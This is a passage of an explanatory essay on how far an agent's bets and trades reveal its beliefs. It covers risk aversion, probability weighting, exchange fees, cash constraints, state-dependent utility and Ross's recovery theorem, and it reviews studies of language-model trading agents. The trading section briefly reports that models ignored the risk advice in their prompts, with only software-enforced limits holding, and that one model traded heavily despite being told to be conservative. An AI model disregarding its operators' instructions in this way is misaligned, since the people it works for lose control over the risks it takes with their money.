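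Andersen and colleagues also give an example in which risk aversion makes a belief look stronger. A person with a credence of 0.75 must bet a dollar with each of nine bookmakers, whose odds put the event's chance at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. A risk-neutral person would bet on the event with the seven bookmakers who put it below 75%, and against it with the other two. Someone with a gamma of 0.57 who ignored their other wealth would bet on it with all nine, because a bet against it would probably lose. An observer who assumed risk neutrality would then infer a credence of at least 0.90. If the person could keep the dollar instead, they would bet on the event only when the odds put its chance at about 52% or less. An observer therefore needs to know whether the agent could have declined to bet.

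### Probability weighting

People often refuse small bets that are in their favour, and the diminishing marginal utility of money can't plausibly explain this. Rabin considers a person who, at any level of wealth, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If diminishing marginal utility were the reason, they would also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

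The same problem arises if the example agent, which has 1,000 dollars, will pay at most 70 cents for a single contract it thinks is worth 80 cents. Its gamma would have to be about 1,000. With that gamma, it would stake less than a dollar in total on these contracts if they were priced at 60 cents each.

This reasoning assumes that the observer already knows the agent's credence. *Calibrating the Subjective* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that when the probabilities are the agent's own, an agent that turns down one bet can only be inferred to turn down more extreme and less desirable ones. The agent that pays 70 cents may simply have a credence of 0.70.

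Another possible explanation is probability weighting. In rank-dependent utility theory, an agent doesn't multiply the value of the better outcome by its credence, but by a decision weight that depends on the credence. For a one-dollar contract and an agent that values every dollar equally,

break-even price = w(credence),

where w is the agent's weighting function. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, gives the example of Bob, who knows that a coin is fair but will pay no more than 10 cents for a dollar on heads. Reading his price as a probability would give 0.10, although his credence is 0.50.

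Making the bet smaller doesn't reduce the distortion, because Bob would still pay only a tenth of a cent for a one-cent prize. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) discusses the distinction that the economists Segal and Spivak drew between first-order and second-order risk aversion. A smooth utility function produces second-order risk aversion, in which the total discount for risk shrinks with the square of the stake, so the discount per dollar staked becomes negligible for small bets. Probability weighting produces first-order risk aversion, in which the total discount shrinks only in proportion to the stake, so the discount per dollar stays the same.

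The two-sided correction for delay fails here too. If the weighting function squares the credence, the example agent will pay 64 cents for YES and 4 cents for NO. Dividing the YES price by the sum then gives 0.94 instead of the agent's credence of 0.80. Comparing that sum with the price of a sure dollar reveals the problem. With no wait, the agent will pay a full dollar for a sure dollar, but its YES and NO prices add up to only 68 cents.

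Events of known chance also solve this problem, and the observer doesn't need a formula for the weighting function. If the agent will pay 64 cents for either the contract or a random draw with an 80% chance of paying, its credence is 0.80.

Neth shows how to start without assuming that the agent accepts any stated chance. In Ramsey's test, an agent has a credence of one half in an event if it doesn't care which side of a bet on that event carries the better prize. This test works however the agent weights probabilities. The agent's price for a bet that pays a dollar if such an event happens then gives the weight it attaches to one half. Both methods require the agent to have definite credences that don't depend on which prizes are attached to which events. Andersen and colleagues know of no meaningful way to recover beliefs from people who lack them.

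Horse racing provides evidence of probability weighting. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, analysed all 6.4 million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost 61% on average, while bets on the favourite in each race lost 5.5%. Bettors might accept the worse returns on longshots because they enjoy risk, or because they give small chances too much weight. Either explanation can perfectly fit the returns on simple win bets.

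Snowberg and Wolfers separated the explanations with compound bets, such as naming the first two horses in order. If bettors love risk, the price of a compound bet should depend on its overall chance and the size of its payout. If they overweight small chances, it should depend on the distorted chance of each part. The second model predicted the actual prices better. A weighting function that fits the simple bets closely is

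w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.928).

With this function, an agent with a credence of 0.80 would pay 78 cents for YES, a small error. An agent with a credence of 0.01 would pay 1.6 cents, which overstates its credence by about 60%.

Snowberg and Wolfers call these distortions misperceptions, but note that they could also be preferences. The difference matters for measuring belief because if bettors really think that a 1% chance is 1.6%, then 0.016 is their credence and needs no correction.

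There may also be a limit to how much weighting should affect small bets. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) proves that for any bounded gamble with a positive average payoff, there is some level of other risk at which accepting never lowers, and sometimes raises, the agent's chance of ending up above any given level of wealth. Accepting is then better by any reasonable standard. An agent that has a volatile portfolio and considers all its risks together should therefore accept many small favourable bets, whatever its weighting function. People commonly refuse such bets, probably because they judge each one in isolation.

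### Loss aversion

Rabin prefers a different explanation for caution over small sums, which is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Suppose a lost dollar matters L times as much to the agent as a dollar gained. For small bets,

odds of break-even price = odds of credence / L.

One standard estimate of L for people is 2.25. At that level, an agent with a credence of 0.80 would pay 64 cents for YES and 10 cents for NO. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports estimates for language models from 0.88 to 1.59. The same agent would pay 82 cents for YES at the low end of that range and 72 cents at the high end.

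The observer can remove the effect without knowing L, because risk aversion divides the odds of both prices by the same number. The odds of the agent's credence are the square root of the ratio of the YES odds to the NO odds. Here the odds are 1.78 and 0.111, so the ratio is 16 and its square root is 4, which again gives a credence of 0.80.

This correction assumes that the agent sees a lost stake as a loss. Andersen and colleagues point out that people betting with money the experimenter gave them may see a lost stake only as a failure to win. The same could be true of an AI agent with a play-money account.

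### Prices set by many bettors

A market price adds a further difficulty, because it combines the beliefs and risk attitudes of everyone who trades. Manski's traders, who care only about their average payoff and spend their whole budgets, are a simple case. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* shows that, if budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price only limits what their average credence can be:

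price² < average credence < 2 × price − price².

In October 2002, a contract that would pay if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003 traded at 75 cents. In Manski's model, three quarters of traders have credences above 0.75 at that price. The average credence could be as low as about 0.56, if those traders are only just above 0.75 and everyone else is near zero, or as high as about 0.94, if those traders are close to 1 and everyone else is just below 0.75. The range is narrower for prices near zero or a dollar. Manski suggested asking people for their probabilities directly.

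Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that Manski's traders are unusual because they bet everything whenever the price differs from their credence. Risk-averse traders bet more as the gap between price and credence widens. With logarithmic utility, the number of contracts a trader wants is proportional to this gap. If traders' wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, the price then equals their average credence.

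For example, suppose the example agent trades with a second agent that also has 1,000 dollars and logarithmic utility, but has a credence of 0.40. At 60 cents, the example agent spends 500 dollars on YES and the second agent spends 333 dollars on NO. Each buys 833 contracts, so the market balances at the average of their credences. If the example agent had 3,000 dollars, the price would be 70 cents, because richer traders affect the price more. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that an agent that bets a quarter of the Kelly stake affects the price as if it had a quarter of its wealth. If the example agent bet that fraction with its original 1,000 dollars, the price would be 48 cents, although neither agent's credence had changed.

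With other utility functions, the price can differ from the average credence. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that the difference is usually at most one percentage point when traders' credences span ten points. The difference grows when traders disagree more, and is usually largest for prices near zero or a dollar. Prices move away from 50 cents when gamma is above 1 and towards 50 cents when it is below 1.

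Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices with evidence about beliefs. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush winning traded at 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. They calculated that the average credence consistent with both figures ranged only from 0.54 to 0.59 under various assumptions about utility and the spread of beliefs, though these assumptions matter less when prices are near 50 cents. In a contest on American football games, prices were further from 50 cents than the average of the contestants' stated probabilities, and a gamma of about 5 fitted best. A comparison of stock option prices with a consumer survey suggested a gamma of 1 or 2. Wolfers and Zitzewitz don't consider either figure a robust measure of risk aversion.

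## What do fees, spreads and the need for cash hide?

So far, the example agent could buy any contract at a single price and paid nothing else. On an exchange, it buys at one price and sells at a lower one, pays a fee, and can't use the money it bets until settlement. It may therefore not trade even when its credence differs from the market prices. Suppose for now that the agent values every dollar equally and that contracts pay out immediately.

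### The no-trade band

The ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell a contract. Suppose the ask is 62 cents for YES and 42 cents for NO. Buying one of each costs $1.04, but the pair pays exactly a dollar. The extra 4 cents is the spread. In a comparison of American exchanges, the trade publication InGame (2026) puts typical spreads at one or two cents in busy markets and five to ten cents or more in quiet ones.

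Suppose the exchange also charges a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price) per contract. This adds 1.6 cents to YES and 1.7 cents to NO, so the agent pays 63.6 cents for YES or 43.7 cents for NO. It expects to gain from YES only if its credence is above 0.636, and from NO only if its credence is below 1 − 0.437 = 0.563. It buys neither if its credence is in the no-trade band between 0.563 and 0.636.

If the contract settles later, the agent also compares its costs with the discounted payoff. It buys

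YES if credence > (YES ask + fee) / D,

NO if credence < 1 − (NO ask + fee) / D,

where D is the discount factor. With a year's wait and a 10% return available elsewhere, the band runs from 0.52 to 0.70. The spread accounts for about 4 points of its width, the fee for 3 and the wait for 11.

Inaction therefore only puts limits on the agent's credence. The agent would behave in exactly the same way at 0.53 or 0.69 as at 0.61, the middle of the band, so an observer can't infer from inaction that the credence is near the middle.

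Price changes can narrow the range. Suppose again that contracts pay at once, and the YES ask drops from 62 to 57 cents. The fee brings the cost to 58.7 cents, so if the agent now buys, its credence must be at least 0.587. It didn't buy at 62 cents, so its credence was at most 0.636, which leaves a range of about five points. As with the two stakes in the previous section, this assumes that the agent's credence didn't change with the price.

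### Fees on different exchanges

The 7% fee in the example is Kalshi's. *Trading Fees*, an early schedule filed with the American futures regulator, contains the same formula, and InGame reported that the formula still applied in September 2026. The fee peaks at 1.75 cents for a 50-cent contract and shrinks towards zero as the price approaches zero or a dollar.

Other exchanges would produce different bands from the same two asks:

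| Exchange | Fee per contract | No-trade band | Credence needed to buy YES at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 7% × price × (1 − price) | 0.563–0.636 | 0.053 |
| Polymarket (US) | 5% × price × (1 − price) | 0.568–0.632 | 0.052 |
| Robinhood | 2 cents | 0.560–0.640 | 0.070 |
| FanDuel Predicts | 2% of the payout, if the contract wins | 0.571–0.633 | 0.051 |

The choice of exchange makes little difference for contracts priced in the middle of the range. But for a 5-cent contract, a flat fee of 2 cents raises the credence the agent needs to break even from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase.

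Fees also vary within an exchange. Kalshi charges half its usual rate on contracts about the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indices, according to InGame. Kalshi's *Get Event Fee Changes* describes how the exchange can override the fee for a single event. Rounding can also make very small trades cost more per contract. Kalshi's *Fee rounding* explains that the balances of customers who aren't direct members of the exchange move in whole cents. One YES contract at 62 cents therefore costs such a customer 64 cents, including the fee. The rounding hardly matters for an order of a hundred contracts.

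Kalshi pays interest on open positions, at a rate of about 3.25% a year according to InGame. This interest would narrow the one-year band from 0.52–0.70 to about 0.53–0.68.

### Accepting an offer or posting one

Instead of paying the ask, an agent can post an offer at a better price and wait for someone to accept it. The trader who posts an offer is called the maker, and the one who accepts it is the taker. On Kalshi, makers pay a quarter of the taker's fee, according to InGame, and only some markets charge makers at all, according to Kalshi's *Fees*. That list of markets can change. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*, reported a new charge in August on parlays, which are bets on several outcomes at once.

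Whelan (2025), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, models this choice on Betfair, a large betting exchange. A trader with a strong opinion accepts an existing offer, because it is sure to get the bet. One with a weaker opinion posts an offer and risks finding no taker. If a is the ask, b the price the trader would post and m the chance of a match, then without fees the trader accepts the ask only if

credence > (1 − m) / (1/a − m/b).

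Whelan estimates from the spreads on Betfair that m, the chance that a posted offer is matched, is about 75%. In the example market, someone who wants to buy YES can accept the ask of 62 cents or post an offer at 58 cents. If m is 75%, an agent accepts the ask only if its credence is above 0.78, and posts at 58 cents if its credence is between 0.58 and 0.78.

Accepting an offer could therefore be stronger evidence of a high credence than the price alone suggests. But the threshold depends heavily on how likely the agent thinks a match is, and it falls to 0.67 if the agent thinks the chance is 50%. An observer who doesn't know what the agent expects, or whether it considered posting, can rely only on the bound set by the price and fee.

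The model also makes complete inaction harder to explain. An agent with a credence of 0.60 would expect to gain by posting offers to buy YES at 58 cents and NO at 38 cents. An agent that posts neither may not have thought of posting, or its software may not allow it. It may also worry that other traders will accept its offer only when they have seen news that it hasn't. Whelan's traders don't have this worry because, although they disagree, none of them is better informed than the others.

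### The shadow value of cash

An agent with limited cash doesn't buy every contract that looks profitable, only the ones that beat its other options. The shadow value of cash is what one more dollar would be worth to the agent in its best alternative use. If we measure it in dollars on the settlement date, the agent buys YES only if

credence / (YES ask + fee) > shadow value.

For an agent whose best alternative is a safe 10% return, the shadow value is 1.10 for a one-year wait, and the rule is the same as discounting. But the best alternative may be another bet. Suppose the example agent, whose credence is 0.80, can buy YES at the ask of 62 cents for an expected return of 26%. If it has found another bet with an expected return of 30% over the same period, and has cash for only one, it will skip this contract. The no-trade band now runs from 0.43 to 0.83.

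The two-sided correction for delay also works here. When the shadow value of cash is 1.30, the agent's break-even prices are 61.5 cents for YES and 15.4 cents for NO, which give a credence of 0.80. An observer who corrected only the YES price, using a market interest rate of 10%, would get 0.68 because that rate understates how much cash is worth to the agent.

Raven-Agent, the Polymarket trading agent described in the previous section, has a formula for choosing between bets. Wang and colleagues have it rank contracts by a score that adjusts the expected return for the wait:

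score = (forecast / price − 1) × 30 / days to settlement.

Suppose two contracts each cost 50 cents. Raven-Agent forecasts 0.55 for the one that settles in 30 days and 0.65 for the one that settles in 180 days. The expected returns are 10% and 30%, but the scores are 10% and 5%. If the agent can make only one bet, it picks the 30-day contract and skips the 180-day contract, where it disagrees more with the market. This makes sense if it can keep finding bets as good as the 30-day contract, because six gains of 10% are worth more than one of 30%.

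An observer who knows the formula can still use the skipped contract to put bounds on the agent's forecast. Raven-Agent keeps at most four contracts in each round. Suppose the lowest score among those four was 10%. A 180-day contract at 50 cents would need a forecast of 0.80 to match that score. If the agent skipped both YES and NO at that price, its forecast was between 0.20 and 0.80.

For most contracts, though, there is no forecast to infer. In one run, Raven-Agent scanned 1,544 markets, kept 92 after filtering them for liquidity and other requirements, and analysed 12. We can't infer what it would have forecast for the other 1,532 from the fact that it didn't bet on them.

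### Selling for cash

The need for cash can also make an agent sell a contract for less than it thinks the contract is worth. Suppose the example agent holds a YES contract that it can sell for 58 cents, or 56.3 cents after the fee. If it has found another bet with an expected return of 50% over the same period, it will accept anything above 0.80 / 1.50, or 53.3 cents, so it sells. An observer who ignored its need for cash would conclude that its credence was at most 0.563.

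An agent's decision to keep the contract is better evidence of its credence than inaction by an agent that holds nothing. Suppose the contract settles in a year and the agent could earn 10% elsewhere. Selling for 56.3 cents would give it 61.9 cents by settlement, so an agent that could sell but doesn't must have a credence of at least 0.62. For an agent that holds nothing and does nothing, the lower limit on its credence is only 0.52.

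Some sales don't reflect the agent's judgement. Raven-Agent's code has a stop-loss, which sells any position that has lost more than a fixed share of its cost. If the agent buys YES at 62 cents and the price falls far enough, the code will sell the contract even if the forecast is still 0.80. Another rule stops all new bets after a large enough fall in the account's total value. An observer who didn't account for these rules could wrongly infer that the agent had lost confidence.

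Borrowing would reduce the need for cash. Kalshi plans to allow it for some bets, as Hoffman (2026) reported in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* that Kalshi's clearing house has asked the futures regulator to let a few large traders put up less than the full cost of some contracts. If the example agent had to put up only half the cost at the start and paid nothing for the credit, its one-year band would narrow from 0.52–0.70 to 0.54–0.67.

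### Trading records of AI agents

Several studies have let language models trade on prediction markets or simulated their trades. In Prediction Arena (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. The models chose their own bets and stakes, and all six lost money, between 16% and 31%. Wang and colleagues note that the models often ignored the risk advice in their prompts, and that only limits enforced by software held, such as a 15% cap on any one market.

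Those losses could come from bad forecasts, bad stakes or trading costs. Prophet Arena (2025), a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, scores models' probabilities as well as their returns, which helps to separate these causes. The best models forecast about as well as the market but lost money. Gu and colleagues note that every agent on Prophet Arena's leaderboard made a loss, although several had better accuracy scores than the market. In PolyBench (2026), Cheng and colleagues tested models using records of the offers available at the time, and most lost money, even when their stated probabilities were confident.

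Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the trading rule. They took probabilities that Raven-Agent had produced while trading on Polymarket and replayed the bets under five rules. The forecasts and prices were the same each time:

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on stakes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every bet that looked profitable | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| The same bets, with stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
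| $10 on bets with a gap above five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on bets that passed Raven-Agent's filters | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| The filtered bets, with Raven-Agent's own stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The same forecasts produced such different returns under five betting rules that an observer who saw only the returns might think five forecasters of very different ability had made the bets. One rule made a profit even though the forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

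The sample is too small to show that Raven-Agent's rule is good. Adding 90 bets from an earlier deployment gave a return of 5.9% with fixed stakes, but the 95% interval ran from −4.5% to +16.1%. The evidence that the rules differ is stronger than the evidence of a profit, because the worst rule's interval lies entirely below the best rule's.

Gu and colleagues found a similar contrast in a much larger set of 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. They simulated trades at the prices available when the models made their forecasts, ignoring any effect of the trades on the price. Trading on Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts returned 38.9% when positions were proportional to the gap between forecast and price, but lost everything with full Kelly stakes.

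Betting in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the market was the worst rule in Raven-Agent's replay but the best one for Gemini. The rule does well only if the forecaster tends to be right when it disagrees most with the market, because those bets are the largest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all had better accuracy scores than the market in this data. Raven-Agent's forecasts were often furthest from the market when they were wrong.

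Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi's research arm, also ran a live test. Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026 and turned $200 into $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The agent paid $26.31 in fees, or 13% of its starting money. The exchange filled only 236 of the agent's 396 orders, so a list of completed trades would leave out two fifths of its attempts to act on a forecast.

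The agent adjusted its positions every two hours as forecasts and prices changed. Gu and colleagues show that profit from this kind of trading depends on predicting the next price, not the final outcome. A trader can predict the next price without knowing much about the event. For example, if it notices that a price tends to recover after a sudden fall, it can buy after the fall and sell before settlement.

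*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested a trading rule that did not estimate how likely any event was. The rule bought contracts when the price was low compared with its recent average and sold or hedged when it was high. The test replayed four sets of Kalshi markets from January 2026, on Bitcoin, the weather and American football, with fees included. Each trader started each set with $1,000. The rule made 1.67% overall, while a small language model, gpt-4.1-nano, lost 2.77% and a program that traded at random lost 0.13%.

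The model lost more money than the random program mainly because it traded more. It traded 2,077 contracts, despite a prompt that told it to be conservative, while the random program traded 83. Per contract, the model lost 5.3 cents and the random program 6.2 cents, so the model's larger total loss does not show that its opinions were worse than random. Four sets of markets and one weak model are also too little evidence for a general claim about language models.

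### Inferring credences from profit and loss

If an agent buys contracts and holds them to settlement, its expected profit is

number of contracts × (true probability − price − fee).

The agent's credence doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the profit only through the side the agent chooses and the number of contracts it buys. Gu and colleagues give the example of a forecaster with a credence of 0.90 in an event whose true probability is 0.60. The market price of 50 cents is closer to the truth, but if the forecaster buys YES, it still makes 10 cents a contract on average before fees, the same as it would make with a credence of 0.60.

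The same thing happened with real forecasts. One version of GPT-5.5 had a worse accuracy score than the market but made a simulated return of 16.8%. Gu and colleagues show that when positions follow the gap between forecast and price,

expected profit = accuracy advantage + disagreement − cost of moving the price,

where the accuracy advantage is the forecaster's score minus the market's, and disagreement measures how far the forecast is from the price. For GPT-5.5, the accuracy advantage was −15.4% of the money it spent and disagreement was 32.2%. Its profit shows that it was often on the right side of the market price, but its probabilities were still less accurate than the market's.

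The way an agent places its orders also affects its profit. In Whelan's data on more than 200,000 football matches, traders who accepted offers on longshots before kick-off lost heavily, while those who posted offers roughly broke even on most bets. Two agents with the same credence could therefore make quite different profits because only one was willing to wait for a better price.

Luck makes short records even harder to interpret. Suppose an agent buys one contract on each of many unrelated events, always at 60 cents, and the events happen 64% of the time. Its average profit before fees is 4 cents per bet, with a standard deviation of 48 cents. It would need nearly 600 bets before its expected profit was twice the standard error, far more than the 129 markets in Gemini 3's live test.

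A long record of profits from contracts held to settlement is good evidence that an agent, or the system that trades for it, has information that the price doesn't reflect. The individual trades are better evidence of the agent's credence. If the agent itself chooses to buy YES at 62 cents plus the fee, and does so only for the payoff, its credence is at least 0.636. This bound on its credence at the time of purchase still holds if the event doesn't happen and the agent loses its money.

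## What if the agent already has something riding on the outcome?

So far, the example agent has owned nothing whose value depends on the event. Now suppose it has 1,000 dollars and will receive another 1,000 if the event happens. It has logarithmic utility and a credence of 0.80, contracts pay at once, and trading costs nothing. The agent will pay at most 67 cents for a YES contract. It will also pay at most 0.67 cents for a contract with a one-cent prize, so betting smaller amounts doesn't bring its price closer to its credence.

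### Why small bets don't help

As before, the agent breaks even on a small contract when the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss. But now an extra dollar is worth different amounts in the two outcomes before the agent has bet anything, so

odds of break-even price = odds of credence × v(yes) / v(no),

where v(yes) is the value of an extra dollar to the agent if the event happens, and v(no) its value if the event doesn't.

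The size of the contract doesn't appear in the formula. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 1 / wealth, which is 1/2,000 if the event happens and 1/1,000 if it doesn't. The contract pays when the agent is richer and an extra dollar is worth half as much to it, so the agent's odds of 4 become odds of 2, or a price of 0.67.

The size of the bonus relative to the agent's wealth matters. An agent with 100,000 dollars and the same bonus would pay 79.8 cents. An agent that values every dollar equally would pay the full 80 cents, no matter how large the bonus is.

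The checks from earlier sections don't reveal the problem. The agent will pay up to 33 cents for NO, so its YES and NO prices add up to one dollar, the same amount it would pay for a sure dollar. Dividing the YES price by the sum therefore still gives 0.67. Comparing the contract with a random draw of known chance works for an agent that weights probabilities, but it fails here too. This agent is indifferent between the contract and a draw with a 67% chance of paying, because the draw might pay when the agent has no bonus and values the dollar more.

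The agent may even bet against its own opinion. If YES trades at 75 cents and NO at 25, the agent does best to spend about 133 dollars on NO, even though it expects each NO contract to pay only 20 cents on average. This is called hedging, which means taking a bet to reduce a risk the agent already bears. An observer who didn't know about the bonus and read the bet as an ordinary Kelly stake would infer a credence of 0.65 in YES.

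An observer who knows about the bonus can correct for it by counting it as part of the agent's wealth. After the hedge, the agent will have 1,867 dollars if the event happens and 1,400 if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.33. The price of 75 cents corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the wealth ratio gives 4 to 1, or a credence of 0.80.

Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, studied how an expert's existing stake in an event affects three ways of eliciting its probability: comparisons with lotteries, scoring rules, and notes that pay if the event occurs. All three give the right answer if the expert's utility is linear in money. If it isn't, shrinking the payments makes the answers approach the expert's credence, but only if the expert has nothing else riding on the event, which they call the no-stakes condition. When the expert does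 have other stakes, all three methods can give the wrong answer.

Experiments often break this condition. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) note in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* that many experimenters pay people both to play a game and to predict its result. Some keep the payments for predictions very small, such as 10 cents, to prevent the two tasks from interacting. By the formula above, this doesn't remove the effect of the game's payoffs, and it gives people little reason to think about their predictions. One experiment avoided the problem by asking spectators, who weren't playing, to predict the result.

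### Insurance and risk-neutral probabilities

If an agent's existing stake makes money more valuable to it when the event happens, it will pay more for YES than its credence justifies, instead of less. Suppose an agent with 1,000 dollars and logarithmic utility thinks there is a 1% chance of a fire that would cost it 900 dollars. An extra dollar would be worth ten times as much to the agent after a fire as without one, so it will pay 9.2 cents for a small contract that pays a dollar if a fire happens. Its risk-neutral probability of a fire is therefore 0.092, although its credence is 0.01.

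This is why insurance sells for more than the average claim. The forum post *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* points out that competition between insurers, who don't care whether a particular driver crashes, pushes the price of car insurance down towards the real probability. But insurers still need a profit, and their margins change over time, so an observer can't recover the probability by subtracting a fixed amount from the price.

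Competition does less to bring prices in line with probabilities when an event affects nearly everyone. Few investors are better off in a recession, so few will sell protection against one cheaply. In *The Recovery Theorem*, Ross (2015) reports that option prices imply a higher chance of a 25% fall in American shares within a month than past returns do. Investors may expect more crashes than there have been, or they may be willing to pay a lot for money that arrives in a crash. We can't tell which from the price of one option.

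*Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* also describes an England football fan with 10 dollars and logarithmic utility, who thinks England has a 50% chance of winning a tournament. The fan values a win at 10 dollars and a defeat at minus 8. This is like having 20 dollars after a win and 2 after a defeat, so the fan will pay up to 91 cents for a contract that pays if England loses.

The example depends on treating happiness as a form of wealth. If a win makes the fan happier but a dollar buys just as much satisfaction after a win as after a loss, then v(yes) equals v(no) and the fan's break-even price is 50 cents. Caring about an outcome distorts a bet only if the outcome changes how much the agent values the payoff.

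### Ross's recovery theorem

Ross argued that a full enough set of prices can separate probabilities from the value of money. Suppose the economy is always in either a boom or a slump, and an observer knows what investors in each state would pay for a dollar next year:

| Current state | Dollar paid if next year is a boom | Dollar paid if next year is a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 72 cents | 22.5 cents |
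| Slump | 36 cents | 45 cents |

In a boom, a sure dollar next year costs 72 + 22.5 = 94.5 cents. The risk-neutral probability of a slump is therefore 22.5 / 94.5, or 0.238.

Ross assumes that each price has the form

price = δ × h(next state) / h(current state) × probability,

where δ is a constant discount for time and h is the value of an extra dollar in each state. The probabilities of moving from any state must also add up to one. It follows that an asset paying 1 / h in each state always costs δ times what it would pay in the current state, because its payoffs cancel out the differences in the value of money.

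The observer can look for this asset without knowing h. In this example, it pays a dollar in a boom and 80 cents in a slump. It costs 72 + 0.80 × 22.5 = 90 cents in a boom and 36 + 0.80 × 45 = 72 cents in a slump, which in each case is 90% of what it pays in that state. So δ is 0.90, and a dollar is worth 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 times as much in a slump as in a boom. The probability that a slump follows a boom is 0.225 / (0.90 × 1.25), or 0.20.

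The theorem says that there is always exactly one solution of this kind, given three assumptions:

- Prices leave no opportunity for a riskless profit.
- The economy can eventually get from any state to any other.
- Prices depend on the value of money only through the ratio in the formula. Ross calls this transition independence.

The observer also needs the prices that investors would pay in states other than the current one. Ross estimated these from options on the S&P 500 share index that expired on different dates, assuming the table of prices stays the same over time.

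Ross also proved a limitation of the method. If the interest rate is the same in every state, the method returns the risk-neutral probabilities unchanged. A sure dollar then always costs the same fraction of its payoff, so it is the asset the observer is looking for, and the observer concludes that money is equally valuable in every state. Ross notes that the result does not hold when the number of possible states is unlimited.

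### What the theorem recovers instead

Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014), in *Misspecified Recovery*, replied that the method generally recovers something other than investors' beliefs. Without Ross's assumptions, an observer of two states has four prices but six unknowns: two independent probabilities and four adjustments for the value of money. Doubling a probability and halving its adjustment leaves the price the same.

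Transition independence removes this freedom, but it also rules out some plausible ways the value of money could change. Suppose the chance of a slump is 20% every year, and each slump permanently cuts investors' wealth by 20%. With logarithmic utility, each slump permanently raises the value of a dollar by 25%. If δ is 0.90, a dollar paid in a boom costs 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 cents, and a dollar paid in a slump costs 0.90 × 1.25 × 0.20 = 22.5 cents, whatever the current state. The interest rate never changes, so the theorem makes no correction and gives a 23.8% chance of a slump instead of 20%.

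The ratio of the recovered probability to the real one is 1.19 for a slump and 0.95 for a boom. The theorem recovers the right probabilities only if every ratio is one. Borovička and colleagues call the product of these ratios over time the martingale component. They argue that asset prices give evidence of a large martingale component.

According to QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Misspecified recovery*, the method works when people's consumption always returns to a steady trend and their risk aversion is constant. It can fail when shocks are permanent, because the recovered probabilities then include an adjustment for long-term risk. In the lecture's examples of failure, these probabilities overstate the chance of bad long-run conditions.

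The method has also done badly in practice. Jackwerth and Menner (2020), in *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, found that the distributions the method recovered for the S&P 500 were incompatible with later returns and didn't predict them. Adding economically reasonable constraints made the results worse. They could not reject two simpler methods, one that assumed a particular utility function and one that used past returns.

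### The same bets from different beliefs

For a single agent, the problem remains even if the observer can offer it every possible bet. An agent whose break-even price is 67 cents could have any of these combinations of credence and value:

| Credence | Value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if not | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
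| 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.67 |

If the relative value is the same at every level of wealth, agents in all four rows with otherwise identical utility functions would make the same choices among bets of any size.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility with a single set of probabilities. But Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that these probabilities are unique only by a tacit convention that the utility of a payoff doesn't depend on which event occurs. The axioms don't rule out utility that does depend on the event, which economists call state-dependent, so the probabilities in Savage's theorem need not be the agent's beliefs.

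Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates the difficulty with a story that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and an observer wants to know how likely he thinks it is to succeed. Suppose his credence is 0.50, but he would enjoy money half as much if she died. He will then pay up to 67 cents for a contract that pays $1 if she lives. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the observer could not detect the distortion from them. If he would not care about money at all without her, he will pay nothing for a contract that pays if she dies, as if he thought her death impossible.

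An observer can detect some kinds of state-dependence from an agent's bets. Suppose Mr Smith's utility is equal to the money he wins if his wife lives, but to the square root of his winnings if she dies. He thinks she has a 50% chance of dying, and that another event, which can happen only if she lives, has a 10% chance. He would rather bet on the other event when the prize is $100, but on her death when the prize is $9. The first choice suggests that he thinks the other event is more likely than her death, and the second suggests the opposite, so the observer can tell that something is wrong, though not what he believes.

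The inferred probability can also depend on the currency of the bet. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point with dollars and yen in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Suppose an AI agent wants money only to buy computing time, values each hour equally, and has a credence of 0.80 that the price of an hour will halve this year. If both sides of a bet on this event pay at the end of the year, the agent's break-even price is 0.80 when the bet is in hours. When the bet is in dollars, each dollar buys twice as much if the event happens, so the odds double from 4 to 8 and the price is 0.89. An observer who assumes that dollars have constant value infers a different credence from one who assumes that hours do, and neither can tell from the bets alone who is right.

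### The argument and its remedies

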